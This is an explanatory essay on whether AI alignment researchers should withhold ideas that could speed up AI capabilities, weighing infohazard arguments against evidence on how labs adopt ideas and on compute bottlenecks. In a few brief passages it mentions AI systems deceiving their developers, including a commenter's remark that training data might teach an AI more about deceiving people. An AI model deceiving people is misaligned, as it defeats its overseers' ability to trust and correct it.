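# Do Alignment Researchers' Ideas Speed Up AI? Ideas, Compute and the Cost of Self-Censorship

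## The case for keeping AI ideas private, and the reply

Capabilities research makes AI systems more powerful, or cheaper to train and run. Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what people intend. The most capable systems come from a handful of companies called frontier labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Training these systems takes enormous amounts of compute, or processing power, measured in chips or arithmetic operations (FLOP). Some alignment researchers work inside these labs. Others work at universities, at small non-profits or alone, and many of them discuss their research publicly on two linked websites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

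To make a model do what people want, an alignment researcher has to understand something about how it learns, and may then also see how to make it learn faster. Alignment researchers therefore worry that by publishing, they may give the frontier labs a capabilities idea, an insight that could make AI more powerful, whether or not its author was looking for one. Some keep such ideas private for this reason. Others think this habit does a lot of damage to alignment research and barely affects the labs.

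The worry about sharing ideas comes from a wish for advanced AI to arrive later. The people in this dispute fear above all that somebody will build superintelligence, AI that outthinks humans at practically everything, before anyone knows how to give it the right goals. Many of them expect that such a system would kill everyone. Nobody knows how long alignment will take, and *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* treats it as quite possible that the job is on the scale of the Apollo programme. If so, delaying advanced AI would give researchers more time to finish it.

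That wish has since spread well beyond the forums. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported on a July statement in which lab employees asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if necessary. Two months later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to work on alignment. But Amodei also thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to show the failures that researchers need to study. If he is right, a month of delay was worth much less when the argument over publishing began than it is now. Someone who expects alignment to come mainly from slow theoretical work would value those early months more.

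### Knowledge that is dangerous to spread

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" in 2011 for the risk that true information can carry, according to LessWrong's *Information Hazards* page. In *Don't use infohazard for collectively destructive info*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the debate about AI risk, complained that people were using the word for two different things. One is information that harms the person who hears it, such as a spoiler. The other, which Yudkowsky calls an "exfohazard", is harmless to the person who knows it but dangerous once widely known. The DNA sequence of smallpox is an example, and society would be better off if nobody had it. Someone who knows an exfohazard may even profit by using or selling it, so they have no self-interested reason to keep quiet.

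*Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models* gives AI capability insights as its main example of information that is dangerous to spread. Researchers disagree widely about which ideas are dangerous, so an idea that worries one may seem trivial to another. If everyone repeats whatever they consider harmless, the secrets that really matter will leak too, or people will stop confiding in anyone outside their own circle. The paper proposes, roughly, that a researcher who hears an idea from a colleague who thinks it dangerous should keep it private until the date they would otherwise have learned it. Under this rule, confiding an idea never makes it spread sooner, whoever turns out to be right about the danger.

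### Leake's argument

Tamsin Leake's *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, posted on LessWrong on 2 May 2024, makes the bluntest case for keeping AI ideas private. Leake is co-founder and head of research at Orthogonal, which works on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of having goals and acting on them. The post argues that basically all ideas about AI are potentially exfohazards, meaning information that is harmful if it spreads, and that alignment researchers should share theirs only in private, with people they trust.

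Leake first argues that alignment researchers need to succeed before capabilities researchers do, which is different from succeeding as fast as possible. An idea that brought alignment forward by one month and superintelligence by two would therefore do harm. By this reasoning, a publication is worthwhile only if it helps alignment more than it helps capabilities.

Leake thinks hardly any AI ideas should be made public, because building an aligned superintelligence is harder than building just any superintelligence, and far more people, with far more money, are attempting the easier task. (*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* gives an older, rough count of 100,000 capabilities researchers in machine learning and 300 in alignment.) Both groups can use a public idea. Alignment designs are also fragile. If developers get a few details wrong, through haste or carelessness, they produce a powerful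 AI with the wrong goals. Leake thinks the case for privacy is even stronger for work that makes AI understandable or helpful, since a helpful AI will help anyone. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, explained in the comments that if many people want to build general AI without making it safe, technology that helps developers build whatever they want will have bad consequences.

Leake also argues that alignment suffers more than capabilities research when there is less time, because more of its work is sequential and can't be sped up by adding staff. Leake's next premise is that if people who focus on alignment tend to be better reasoners, they already have more of the insights they need than capabilities researchers do, and so gain less from reading each other's ideas. This last premise looks weak. A capabilities researcher can change a model, train it and see whether the scores improve.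 Many alignment questions have no such test, and as the commenter LawrenceC pointed out to Leake, people without a test need criticism from colleagues more.

Leake's conclusion is so sweeping because it counts even small effects. To the objection that an idea will not have much impact, Leake answers that helping capabilities even slightly more than alignment is still bad, and the size of the difference hardly matters, because the chance of catastrophe depends on many small contributions. To the objection that an idea is already public, Leake answers that some public ideas are better known than others. Barely anyone focuses on the ideas that would help them most, so merely pointing at a known idea can still promote it. In Leake's image, if a ship has 85% sailed, it is better not to bring it up to 87%. Labelling an idea as frightening does not prevent this, because readers can use the label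 to find powerful ideas.

But the rule about direction counts against a publication only if that publication helps capabilities more than alignment, and people disagree about whether most alignment research does. LawrenceC thought the dispute mostly came down to this. If present alignment research does nothing for alignment, readers should accept Leake's conclusion, and might as well ask for the research to stop altogether. Those who believe it does some good would expect, by default, that work aimed at alignment helps alignment more than capabilities. The size of the harm also matters if keeping ideas private has drawbacks, because the benefit of publishing may then outweigh a very small harm.

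Because no infrastructure existed for sharing such research privately, Leake advised people to keep their insights to themselves and, if they found that hard, to stop thinking about AI. Leake acknowledged that this would make alignment harder to solve, though not impossible, and still preferred it to the status quo. Leake softened this position somewhat in the comments, allowing that research on what goal to give an AI tends to be good to publish, as do decision theory and similar theoretical work, much of it close to Orthogonal's own field. Leake also said the post was meant to get people to weigh a decision that some of them were not weighing enough.

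### Two milder positions

The research Leake would rather see unpublished includes interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. The dilemma is hardest here because looking inside a model may be the only way to find out whether it is deceiving its developers, but it can also show engineers what to improve.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had taken this up a year earlier. Soares (2023), in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, supports the research and considers it some of the best that a large number of people can make gradual progress on. Soares guesses that the field is not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities, and says it needs to grow, which secrecy would hinder. But Soares worries that if the research succeeds, the field will start stumbling on serious capabilities improvements before it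 understands models well enough to matter for safety, and will have to go private before it reaches that understanding. Soares would like to see a network across organisations whose members share freely with each other and promise not to use what they learn to push the frontier. The post says this tradeoff has no good solution and leaves researchers to weigh it themselves.

The plan depends on people recognising a dangerous insight before they publish it, which is hard in a field that has spent years getting used to openness. A commenter under Soares's post objected instead that the plan treats interpretability as a matter of big insights and so overlooks the harm secrecy does. The field's real product may be a software toolkit, and toolkits improve because thousands of people use them, report problems and fix them, as happened with the programming libraries on which AI research runs. The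 commenter would gladly accept AI capabilities being six months further along in return for a world where every developer could, and routinely did, inspect the inner workings of models.

An Alignment Forum post of April 2023 considers, case by case, whether to publish interpretability research. It was prompted partly by H3, a new design for language models. According to a comment on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, people in AI safety had worried on Twitter that H3 was a capabilities advance resulting from interpretability, though the commenter doubted that it should change anyone's mind much. The Alignment Forum post describes several ways interpretability research could advance capabilities. An attempt to make a network more readable might directly make it more capable, though no example had turned up. A finding might give someone else the idea for a better design. Two capabilities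 papers, for instance, had cited Anthropic's work on induction heads, which are small mechanisms in a language model that spot a repeated passage and continue it as before. Interpretability tools might also speed up ordinary engineering, as a debugger does.

This record showed little harm, but perhaps only because interpretability could do so little at the time. If tools that are more useful for safety also tend to be more useful for capabilities, as is likely according to the post, a field that has done no harm may just be too weak to help with either. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* has since credited the long study of attention, the mechanism a language model uses to relate the words of a text to one another, with many fundamental improvements to models. Much of that study was looser and more ad hoc than typical interpretability research, but it is still evidence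 that understanding models better can produce spillover, the part of alignment research that ends up helping capabilities research.

The April 2023 post advises caution because most findings change nothing but a few change a great deal. An author who has published five minor results without harm should therefore not conclude that a major one is safe, and nobody can take a result back once it is online. The post recommends sharing a foundational insight about how networks work with a few trusted people and organisations first, while one more example of a well-known mechanism can be shared anywhere. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who contributed an opinion to the post, cared more about the choice of topic than audience, since research that would do direct harm if published is probably not worth doing. Nanda also thought newcomers should worry less, because a first project without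 a mentor will probably not produce good research, let alone an accidental capabilities advance.

### The reply, and the common ground

Critics of self-censorship accept that sharing an idea could do harm, but think it usually doesn't. They argue that an outsider's idea is rarely new to the labs, which keep much of their work secret, so outsiders easily mistake an old idea for a new one. The labs also rarely notice such ideas, because untested ideas are plentiful and people at the labs have little reason to believe a stranger's. Under Leake's post, leogao argued along these lines, and the alignment researcher John Wentworth calls this default outcome the "Nobody Cares" model. If compute and slow experiments are what hold a lab back, ideas are usually not the bottleneck either. On this view, the counterfactual effect of sharing an idea, compared with staying silent, is close to nothing. The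 critics see the harm from silence as certain, because colleagues cannot build on or correct an idea they have never read. Ryan Greenblatt reckoned that because alignment researchers are so few, their silence takes a far bigger share out of alignment research than out of capabilities research.

Both sides agree that people worried about AI risk should not do or publish direct capabilities work. In *Request: stop advancing AI capabilities*, Soares (2023) asked everyone who pushes the frontier "directly and purposefully for its own sake" to stop, but exempted alignment researchers whose work has capabilities side effects. In a reply to Leake, leogao likewise defends alignment researchers who might help capabilities by accident, but tells those who work on capabilities directly to stop. LawrenceC, who otherwise criticizes Leake's post, would want anyone who finds an easy way to make training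 more efficient, and has confirmed by experiment that it works, to reconsider publishing it.

There is less agreement outside these forum threads. In *I Would Have Solved Alignment* (2023), the pseudonymous author 307th calls this view probably the point with the most consensus, then argues against it. 307th argues that if everyone who worries about AI leaves capabilities work, people who don't worry will build the most powerful systems, and the leading experts will tell governments that consult them that there is no danger. Amodei makes a related argument in defence of Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that a careful company in the lead can move its competitors towards safer practice, though he concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field.

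Suppose an alignment researcher has an unpublished idea and doesn't want to build anything dangerous. Whether to share it depends on whether anyone at a frontier lab would use it, whether those labs are short of good ideas or of compute, and how much alignment research loses when researchers stop telling each other what they think.

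## How an idea gets from a forum post into a lab's model

An outsider's idea can speed up AI only if the labs don't already have it and someone who could act on it comes across it. That person then has to believe it and persuade a lab to devote compute to it. Critics of self-censorship think nearly every idea fails at one of these steps.

In an invented example, Ana, an alignment researcher, studies why language models partly lose their safety training when developers train them further on something else. She notices that a model retains a text much better if it is trained on the text again just before it would have forgotten it, which is how people use flashcards. This could help preserve safety training. It might also let a lab train any model with less compute, by not repeating texts the model still remembers. Ana wonders whether to post the idea.

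### Originality

Ana's idea probably isn't new. One commenter on the Alignment Forum argued that an alignment researcher is very unlikely to have a key idea that all capabilities researchers will miss for long, because there are so many of them and some are extremely smart. The commenter's example was chain-of-thought prompting, asking a model to work through a problem step by step before it answers. The alignment company Conjecture reportedly kept the technique secret for a month or two, while several other people came up with it independently and some of them published it.

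Labs keep so much secret that a literature search can't show whether they already have Ana's idea. The Alignment Forum commenter suggested that if she has had it for more than six months and still can't find it in print, there is probably a reason. The idea may not work, or a lab may be using it secretly, and in either case her post would do little harm. Another commenter proposed running ideas past someone at a lab and sharing those the person finds unoriginal, but this would also reveal any original ideas to the lab.

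A LessWrong post on how freely people should discuss the limits of language models gives a reason to expect some original ideas from outside the labs. People who want AI to slow down think the labs are wrong about something important. If they are right, they presumably understand minds better than the labs do in some ways, so they should sometimes have good ideas that the labs would miss. That seems plausible for general theories of how minds work, but less convincing for Ana's flashcards, since someone can be right that AI is dangerous without knowing anything special about training it.

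Scientific advances differ in how much they depend on one person. Beren Millidge, a researcher who used to work at Conjecture, argued that progress in almost every field comes from large numbers of people building on each other's work, and that fear of dangerous ideas rests on an exaggerated belief in lone geniuses. A LessWrong commenter responding to Millidge's essay offered Claude Shannon's information theory as a counterexample. Engineers had assumed that different kinds of information needed different kinds of channel. Shannon showed that every channel has a single capacity, measured in bits, and can carry any stream of messages almost without error as long as the stream contains less information than that. According to the commenter, nobody else was close to this. The transistor also came from Shannon's employer, Bell Labs, but several groups were already working on that problem, and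 its inventors probably made little difference to when it arrived.

A sceptic in the same discussion asked for one practical task that would have taken at least five years longer without Shannon. The argument settled on error-correcting codes, which add extra bits to a message so that the receiver can repair it. The sceptic thought engineers would soon have worked out such codes by hand once they had digital computers to run them. The gain was also modest, since protecting four bits of data took seven bits instead of the ten a cruder method needed. Someone replied that people could have used such codes decades earlier, for instance on noisy transatlantic telegraph lines, but didn't. Richard Hamming, who shared an office with Shannon, devised the first really efficient one within a few years of the theory.

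That is fairly good evidence that Shannon made a difference. The sceptic also dismissed the 30% saving too quickly, on the grounds that transistor costs were halving every two or three years. At that rate, a 30% saving equals 12 to 18 months of progress, which is a lot in a dispute where people worry about single months.

Two of the commenters concluded that the important difference was whether people could see a problem to solve. People could see the problem that the transistor solved, but hardly anyone before Shannon suspected there was anything to find. Ana's idea looks like the transistor by this test, because every lab wants cheaper training and everyone in the field knows that models forget. She would have more reason to hesitate if she had discovered a problem nobody knew about.

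### Attention

Even if no lab has thought of Ana's idea, her post will be ignored under Wentworth's "Nobody Cares" model. Wentworth estimates that the median piece of research gets about zero citations, excluding self-citations, and that the median number of people who make any effort to use it is also zero. An idea spreads only if each person who picks it up passes it on to more than one other person on average, and most ideas fall well short of that.

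Wentworth's explanation is the theory-practice gap, the work needed to turn an idea that sounds right into one that demonstrably works. To use Ana's idea, an engineer would need a way to tell, using little compute, when a model is about to forget a given text. Checking billions of texts repeatedly might use more compute than the method saves, and changing the order of texts might disrupt some other part of training. Solving such problems takes at least months, and often requires further insights or tools that don't exist yet. Engineers know that most clever ideas fail at this stage, so they sensibly ignore them until someone shows that they work.

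A flashy demo changes this, because it proves that somebody has already crossed the gap. If Ana released a small model that matched its rivals after half the usual training, engineers would read her post that afternoon. Reputation can have the same effect, since people will look at an untested idea if its author has been right before. Wentworth concludes that theoretical alignment researchers mostly needn't worry about privacy if they meet three conditions:

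- They don't publish flashy demos.
- They don't have much name recognition outside alignment.
- Their work won't immediately or directly advance capabilities by a lot.

If an idea fails the last condition, obscurity isn't enough protection, because even a handful of readers might try it, see a big gain and produce the demo themselves. Wentworth would not publish such an idea and might not tell anyone about it.

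Relying on obscurity also limits what a researcher can do later. If Ana becomes famous in five years, people will go back to her old posts, so Wentworth says she has to commit to staying uninteresting until she is confident that her earlier work is harmless. That commitment is hard to keep, partly because authors are bad at predicting their audience. The LessWrong post on discussing language models' limits followed an earlier argument about those limits, which its author had published thinking that barely anyone would read it. The argument collected about 400 points in readers' votes, which left the author with mixed feelings.

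Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, objected that Wentworth was thinking about the wrong readers. Byrnes worries about the few pioneers who work on the next big idea long before it arrives, not the many engineers who follow whatever is fashionable. He compares AI to a race to build the fastest vehicle. The newspapers follow a contest between trains, while one inventor is trying to build the first rocket and is stuck for lack of heat-resistant tiles. This inventor ignores the train news and reads obscure papers about tiles. In Ana's case, the pioneer might be someone who is designing an AI that keeps learning throughout its life and can't stop it from forgetting. That person would search for everything written on forgetting and find her post, even if few people had upvoted it.

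Wentworth accepted much of this. Wentworth's best guess was that general AI would come from pioneers, who could recognise a useful theory without a demo if they gave it a few days. Wentworth works on abstraction, roughly how minds sort the world into concepts, and there is so little technical work on it that anyone who looked could plausibly find Wentworth's. Wentworth conceded that obscurity protects less well against people who know what to look for.

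The concession also weakens Wentworth's answer to another critic, who had asked how research that nobody notices could help alignment. Wentworth replied that the people who need it will know what to look for, and that ordinary AI researchers mostly won't. But pioneers will also know what to look for, at least when they need the same thing as alignment researchers.

Ideally, Byrnes would work out the whole path to general AI, tell nobody, and publish nothing that lies on it, but Byrnes admits that this is hard to do. The pioneers matter more if advanced AI needs a new kind of system. Frontier labs have since taken language models a very long way, and faster than many people expected. An idea useful only to someone building a new kind of system is therefore less of a worry than it seemed, though anyone who still expects language models to stall has as much reason to worry about it as before.

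### Belief

Suppose an engineer at a frontier lab does read Ana's post. In the reply to Leake, leogao argued that high-level ideas have little value in themselves, and that people take one seriously only if it has strong experimental evidence or the backing of a highly respected researcher. Everyone already has a plan they are convinced will lead to general AI, and they are busy persuading others to work on it. On this view, the labs lack knowledge of which ideas are correct, and Ana's post doesn't provide it.

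LawrenceC agreed, and pointed to the history of deep learning, the method behind today's AI. Some techniques, such as batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training, succeeded for reasons that arguably had little to do with their inventors' explanations. Other brilliant ideas came to almost nothing, including much of the work on Bayesian neural networks, which include estimates of how uncertain their settings are. If even experts' explanations are such a poor guide to what works, an engineer has little reason to trust Ana's.

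Ana could supply the missing evidence by running an experiment, but a positive result would give the labs the information leogao says they most need. LawrenceC thinks that going out of one's way to test a capabilities idea is an obvious sign of doing capabilities research, but also warned that people who are too scared to investigate their insights may keep overrating them. Wentworth suggests keeping a worrying idea private just long enough to try it on some limited case. Most ideas fail, so the test would usually end the worry, and Ana could then talk freely.

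Millidge proposed a stricter standard, under which researchers should call an idea dangerous only when they have strong evidence that it works on real systems at scale and advances capabilities by more than a typical paper at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The idea must also be new to the field and have no particular value for safety. This standard would allow nearly everything, including Ana's post.

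One LessWrong commenter objected that the standard fails for parts of a machine that doesn't exist yet. Rocket fuel doesn't make an aeroplane faster, so nobody could have shown its value by testing it on aeroplanes. For this reason, the commenter considers theoretical neuroscience the most dangerous AI work. Its models do nothing impressive, but each is a small step towards a full understanding of the brain, which would be a recipe for building something as capable.

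Still, the same commenter thought that a random person who correctly named the next big idea in AI would probably do no harm, because nobody would listen. Harm would be more likely if the person were giving a keynote at a major conference, controlled research funding, published code that others could run straight away or had an unusual gift for explaining things. Ana's famous supervisor could therefore create a risk by sharing an idea that would be harmless coming from Ana.

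### Adoption

An engineer who believes in Ana's idea still has to get it into a model, which can take years even if the idea is simple. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the company's first model trained to reason at length before answering. In *Here's something that confuses me about o1/o3*, a LessWrong user asked why nobody had done this sooner, since Google DeepMind had plenty of money and ran many odd experiments in parallel. They guessed that the obvious approach doesn't work without some strange extra tricks. Someone replied that getting any new idea to work in machine learning, even a simple one, takes a lot of work.

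Another LessWrong commenter drew a lesson about secrecy from the same model, o1. The commenter said its core ideas were in circulation by 2022, but OpenAI needed perhaps a year to build a prototype and two years to release a product. The commenter was sure that somebody at each lab had already thought of almost any capabilities idea an alignment researcher might have. The idea is held back because this person may not decide what the lab works on, or may not believe in it enough to spend a limited research budget on it. Mistakes are expensive, especially with ideas that only work at large scale, because testing one could ruin an enormous training run.

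The commenter concluded that people should avoid discussing possible capabilities ideas, even though the argument so far seems to favor publishing. Their reason was that public discussion affects which ideas a lab tries. An argument for an idea may convince a leading researcher, or the idea may stay on that researcher's mind until they think of a version worth trying. A manager also risks less embarrassment from a failed idea if everyone was talking about it when they backed it.

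Suppose a lab has a hundred plausible ideas and enough compute for ten large tests a year. If Ana's flashcards rank 40th on the list, the lab tests them in the fourth year. If a lively discussion lifts them to tenth, the lab tests them in the first. The scarcer compute is, the longer ideas wait, and the more time an idea saves by moving up the list. Someone can therefore agree with the critics that labs are short of compute rather than ideas, and still favour researchers keeping their ideas to themselves.

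However, the lab in this example still runs only ten tests a year, so promoting one idea delays another. Discussion makes the lab faster only if the idea it promotes is better than the one it displaces. If outsiders are worse than the lab at judging which ideas will work, testing the ideas they favor wastes compute and slows the lab down.

The LessWrong post on discussing language models' limits gives some reasons to think that labs choose research directions badly enough for outsiders to help. Large organisations can pursue only a few directions at full strength, and they develop a shared sense of which ones are promising or prestigious. Their specialists also get tunnel vision. OpenAI apparently pays a lot of attention to Twitter, so a popular diagnosis there, such as the claim that language models mainly lack long-term memory, could influence what the company tries next. Each good argument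 might nudge a researcher very slightly in the right direction, and many nudges could add up. The post acknowledges that fashion may also bias these nudges. The nudges are probably right more often than chance, but nobody has measured how often they change a lab's priorities.

Wentworth is less worried about ideas that are already public. If people have discussed an idea before and it hasn't caught on, that is strong evidence that it doesn't spread easily. One more mention will rarely change that unless the speaker has a very large following. This seems right for Ana, who has few readers, but it is less reassuring if a whole community takes up her idea and debates it for weeks.

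### Accumulated ideas and AI readers

The example so far covers a single post by Ana, but researchers publish for years. One of Wentworth's commenters described how that could go wrong. A researcher publishes about 95% of their findings because nearly every one looks too minor to matter. Then a new insight combines with the earlier ones into an obvious advance in capabilities, and the researcher keeps it private. But 95% of what the advance requires is already public, and anyone who thinks about it in the right way may supply the rest. Ana might publish her observation about forgetting, then a theory of why it happens, then a good schedule for repeating texts. She might then find a way to measure when a model is about to forget, using little compute, and keep it private. A stranger who needs such a measure for another purpose may still post one the following month.

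Wentworth doubted that the danger was so large. Wentworth estimated that publishing 95% of the insights needed for something would shorten the average time before an outsider builds it by maybe 10%, and that publishing all of them would shorten it by only about 20%, as long as no flashy demo came with them. Wentworth compared this to a software library. Nobody uses a library that is 95% complete, and a programmer who needs the same function will probably start from scratch. Few people use even a finished library if nobody has shown what it can do.

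These figures are guesses, and even small percentages can mean a lot of time. If outsiders would otherwise have needed ten years, 10% is one year and 20% is two. That hardly matters for one training trick among hundreds, but for a component that advanced AI can't do without, it is about as much time as Amodei hopes to gain by slowing down the whole industry. Wentworth did accept part of the objection, that work which turns out to be useful for alignment is also the most likely to help capabilities.

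Another commenter pointed out that the number of readers will also grow. If alignment becomes a much larger field, other researchers will build on obscure early work and spread its ideas, and one of them may eventually produce the flashy demo that the original author avoided.

The "Nobody Cares" model also assumes that reading takes effort. One commenter told Wentworth that the model fails for text in an AI's training data, because the AI has time to look at everything. The commenter thought the effect was mostly good, since an AI that has read a lot of alignment research should be better at doing it, though it might also learn more about how to deceive people. Someone replied that training data would have very little effect, because any system capable of taking over the world could come up with the same ideas by itself.

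That reply deals with what a very powerful AI might learn, but a lab could also use a weaker one as a research assistant. The LessWrong post on discussing language models' limits describes a hypothetical model in 2027 that can take in a billion tokens, or several hundred million words, at once. A lab asks it to search the internet for good capabilities ideas that people have overlooked. The search would find Ana's post even if nobody had upvoted it, and would find posts from ten years earlier just as easily. Her lack of reputation would also matter less if the model could code her idea and test it on a small network before any engineer had to take an interest. Researchers who rely on obscurity today therefore have to consider how well machines will search in a few years.

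Even with AI readers, labs would still need to run large, expensive tests. Ideas would also become more plentiful, because a model that can judge Ana's idea can probably suggest many like it. A lab with thousands of such suggestions would have less use for hers and an even longer queue for its compute.

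## What the record says about ideas and compute

Critics of self-censorship say labs run short of compute long before they run short of ideas. Several researchers have since checked parts of this claim against the history of language models by working out how much compute past inventions took to develop and how much each one helped.

### What past inventions cost

An algorithmic innovation is a change of method that gives better results from the same compute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 that were used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese lab DeepSeek. All 36 concern pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Barnett used the paper behind each method to estimate how much compute its experiments took.

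Many innovations took very little compute. The Transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models, was developed through experiments on a single machine with eight chips. If a regulator had limited every researcher to eight H100s, a chip labs widely used by 2024, about half of the 36 innovations would still have been possible. A limit equal to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019 would also have allowed about half.

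| Innovation | What it does | Operations in the original experiments | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | Relates the words of a text to one another | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 hours |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Does the Transformer's central calculation with less memory traffic | 6 × 10²⁰ | 22 hours |
| Chinchilla scaling laws (2022) | Divide a compute budget between model size and text | 1 × 10²³ | 5 months |
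| Multi-token prediction (2024) | Trains a model to predict several words at once | 4 × 10²³ | 18 months |

The times assume that the chips run at full theoretical speed, and real experiments would take two or three times as long.

Barnett found that the computation used to develop a new method grew 2.53-fold a year, excluding nine innovations that needed almost none. Computing power per dollar grows only about 1.3-fold a year, so the dollar cost of developing a method nearly doubles annually. If the trend holds, the median innovation of 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. That is more than someone working alone can get, but far less than a frontier lab uses to train a model.

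Barnett's catalogue provides good evidence of what outsiders can do for AI on purpose, but little evidence of how often alignment researchers speed it up by accident. A university group could have afforded to invent half of what went into two leading models, and Barnett classes seven of the 36 methods as academic, including FlashAttention. But six of those seven came from people trying to make models train or run better, and the other began as a way to speed up chemistry simulations on graphics chips. The catalogue also stops at pretraining, so it leaves out reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known case of spillover from alignment research.

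The low figures are also misleading because Barnett counted only experiments that appeared in the original papers on successful methods. If a hundred teams each use as much compute as the Transformer's inventors and one of them finds something, the catalogue includes a hundredth of the total. It also leaves out most of the larger runs that later established whether a method still works in a big model. Labs use a lot of compute on this kind of sorting. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. This fits leogao's view that what labs lack is knowledge of which ideas are correct.

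### Many small gains and two large ones

The usual measure of an innovation's value is its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for a given result. If a method has a gain of 4, a lab can match its old results with a quarter of the compute. The gain may depend on the compute budget, so we write it as f(C), where the old method uses C operations and the new one gets the same result with C/f(C).

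In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues used this measure to investigate an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern Transformer, swapped one component at a time for an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same score. Most of the newer components had each improved efficiency less than twofold.

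The gains also overlapped. If they had multiplied together, the modern model would have been 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of network that most language researchers used before the Transformer, but the measured figure was 7.9. A technique with a reported 1.5-fold gain over a basic model may therefore help a lab much less if the lab already uses several other improvements.

Most of the missing progress seems to come from changes whose value grows with scale. An LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as a Transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to a typical large training budget of 2023 and estimated a 352-fold gain from switching to an early form of Transformer. The Chinchilla scaling laws, which corrected earlier advice that had led developers to build models too large for the amount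 of text they trained on, multiply that gain by 3.7. Everything else the team reviewed multiplies it by another 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. Because gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare them on a logarithmic scale, where the Transformer and Chinchilla changes make up 88% of the total.

That percentage rests on a long extrapolation. The test models had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), thousands of times fewer than a frontier model, and the 352-fold figure depends heavily on the slope of the fitted trend. But when Gundlach and colleagues varied the crucial difference in slope by 25%, the two changes still accounted for most of the gains. A factor of 6.5 in the original 22,000-fold gain remains unexplained. Better training data, which they didn't test, could explain some of it, and so could many small tricks.

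If the picture is roughly right, a typical idea adds little progress even when it works. Barnett cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given result falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a 1.5-fold gain equals four or five months of algorithmic progress. Most of the small changes gained less than this, though the Transformer gained over five years' worth at 2023 budgets. Even the small changes were good enough to become standard, whereas an outsider's idea usually doesn't work at all. If it does, the head start lasts only until someone else finds the same idea.

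Averages are misleading when the distribution is this lopsided. Suppose 999 ideas out of a thousand would each bring advanced AI forward by an hour, and the last one by a year. The average is about ten hours, and about 90% of it comes from one idea. Someone who keeps all thousand private gives up a thousand conversations to prevent one serious leak. Holding back only the big idea would be much better, if its author could recognise it.

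An innovation that pays off at scale may be hard to recognise, because it can look modest in a small test. Gundlach and colleagues even allow that some methods could make small models worse and large ones better. A researcher who follows Wentworth's advice and tries a worrying idea on a limited case might see a gain of 20% and wrongly stop worrying. But engineers who read about the result would also be unimpressed until one of them had the compute to try the idea at a larger scale.

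Barnett thinks that even strict government caps on compute would not dramatically slow algorithmic progress by themselves, while Gundlach and colleagues think that limits on compute could slow it substantially. Much of the disagreement comes from what they measure. Barnett counts every innovation equally, regardless of its value, and looks at who had enough compute to invent it. Gundlach and colleagues measure how much compute the innovation saves, which depends on the size of the model. Eight chips were enough to invent the Transformer, but only a developer with an enormous budget could get a 352-fold gain from it. Researchers outside the largest labs can therefore produce major innovations, but those labs get most of the benefit.

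### Whether thinking can replace compute

Economists treat research labour and compute as inputs that a lab combines to make progress. An outsider's idea adds a little labour, and how much it helps depends on whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets this out with a standard production function. If K is compute, L is research labour and the two carry equal weight, the speed of progress is

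Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ describes how easily one input replaces the other. If ρ is negative and a lab hires without limit while keeping its compute fixed at 1, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and Y stays below (½)^(1/ρ). With ρ at −0.4, close to one estimate for labour and machinery in American manufacturing, even infinitely many researchers would speed up progress by a factor of less than six. With ρ at −0.2 the ceiling is a factor of 32, and with ρ at zero there is no ceiling.

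Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), instead. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a lab that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher. The two inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1, in which case a shortage of either holds back the other.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and got opposite answers from two models. In their basic model σ is 2.58, because compute became much cheaper relative to wages and the labs bought far more of it per employee. Their second model accounts for the growth in experiment size by counting how many experiments near the size of a frontier model a lab could run, and there σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible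 in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without more large experiments.

The data can't show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that every lab in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio a news outlet reported for OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year that implies nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs. A constant error in this ratio would cancel out of the calculation, but if the ratio changed over the decade, both answers could be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

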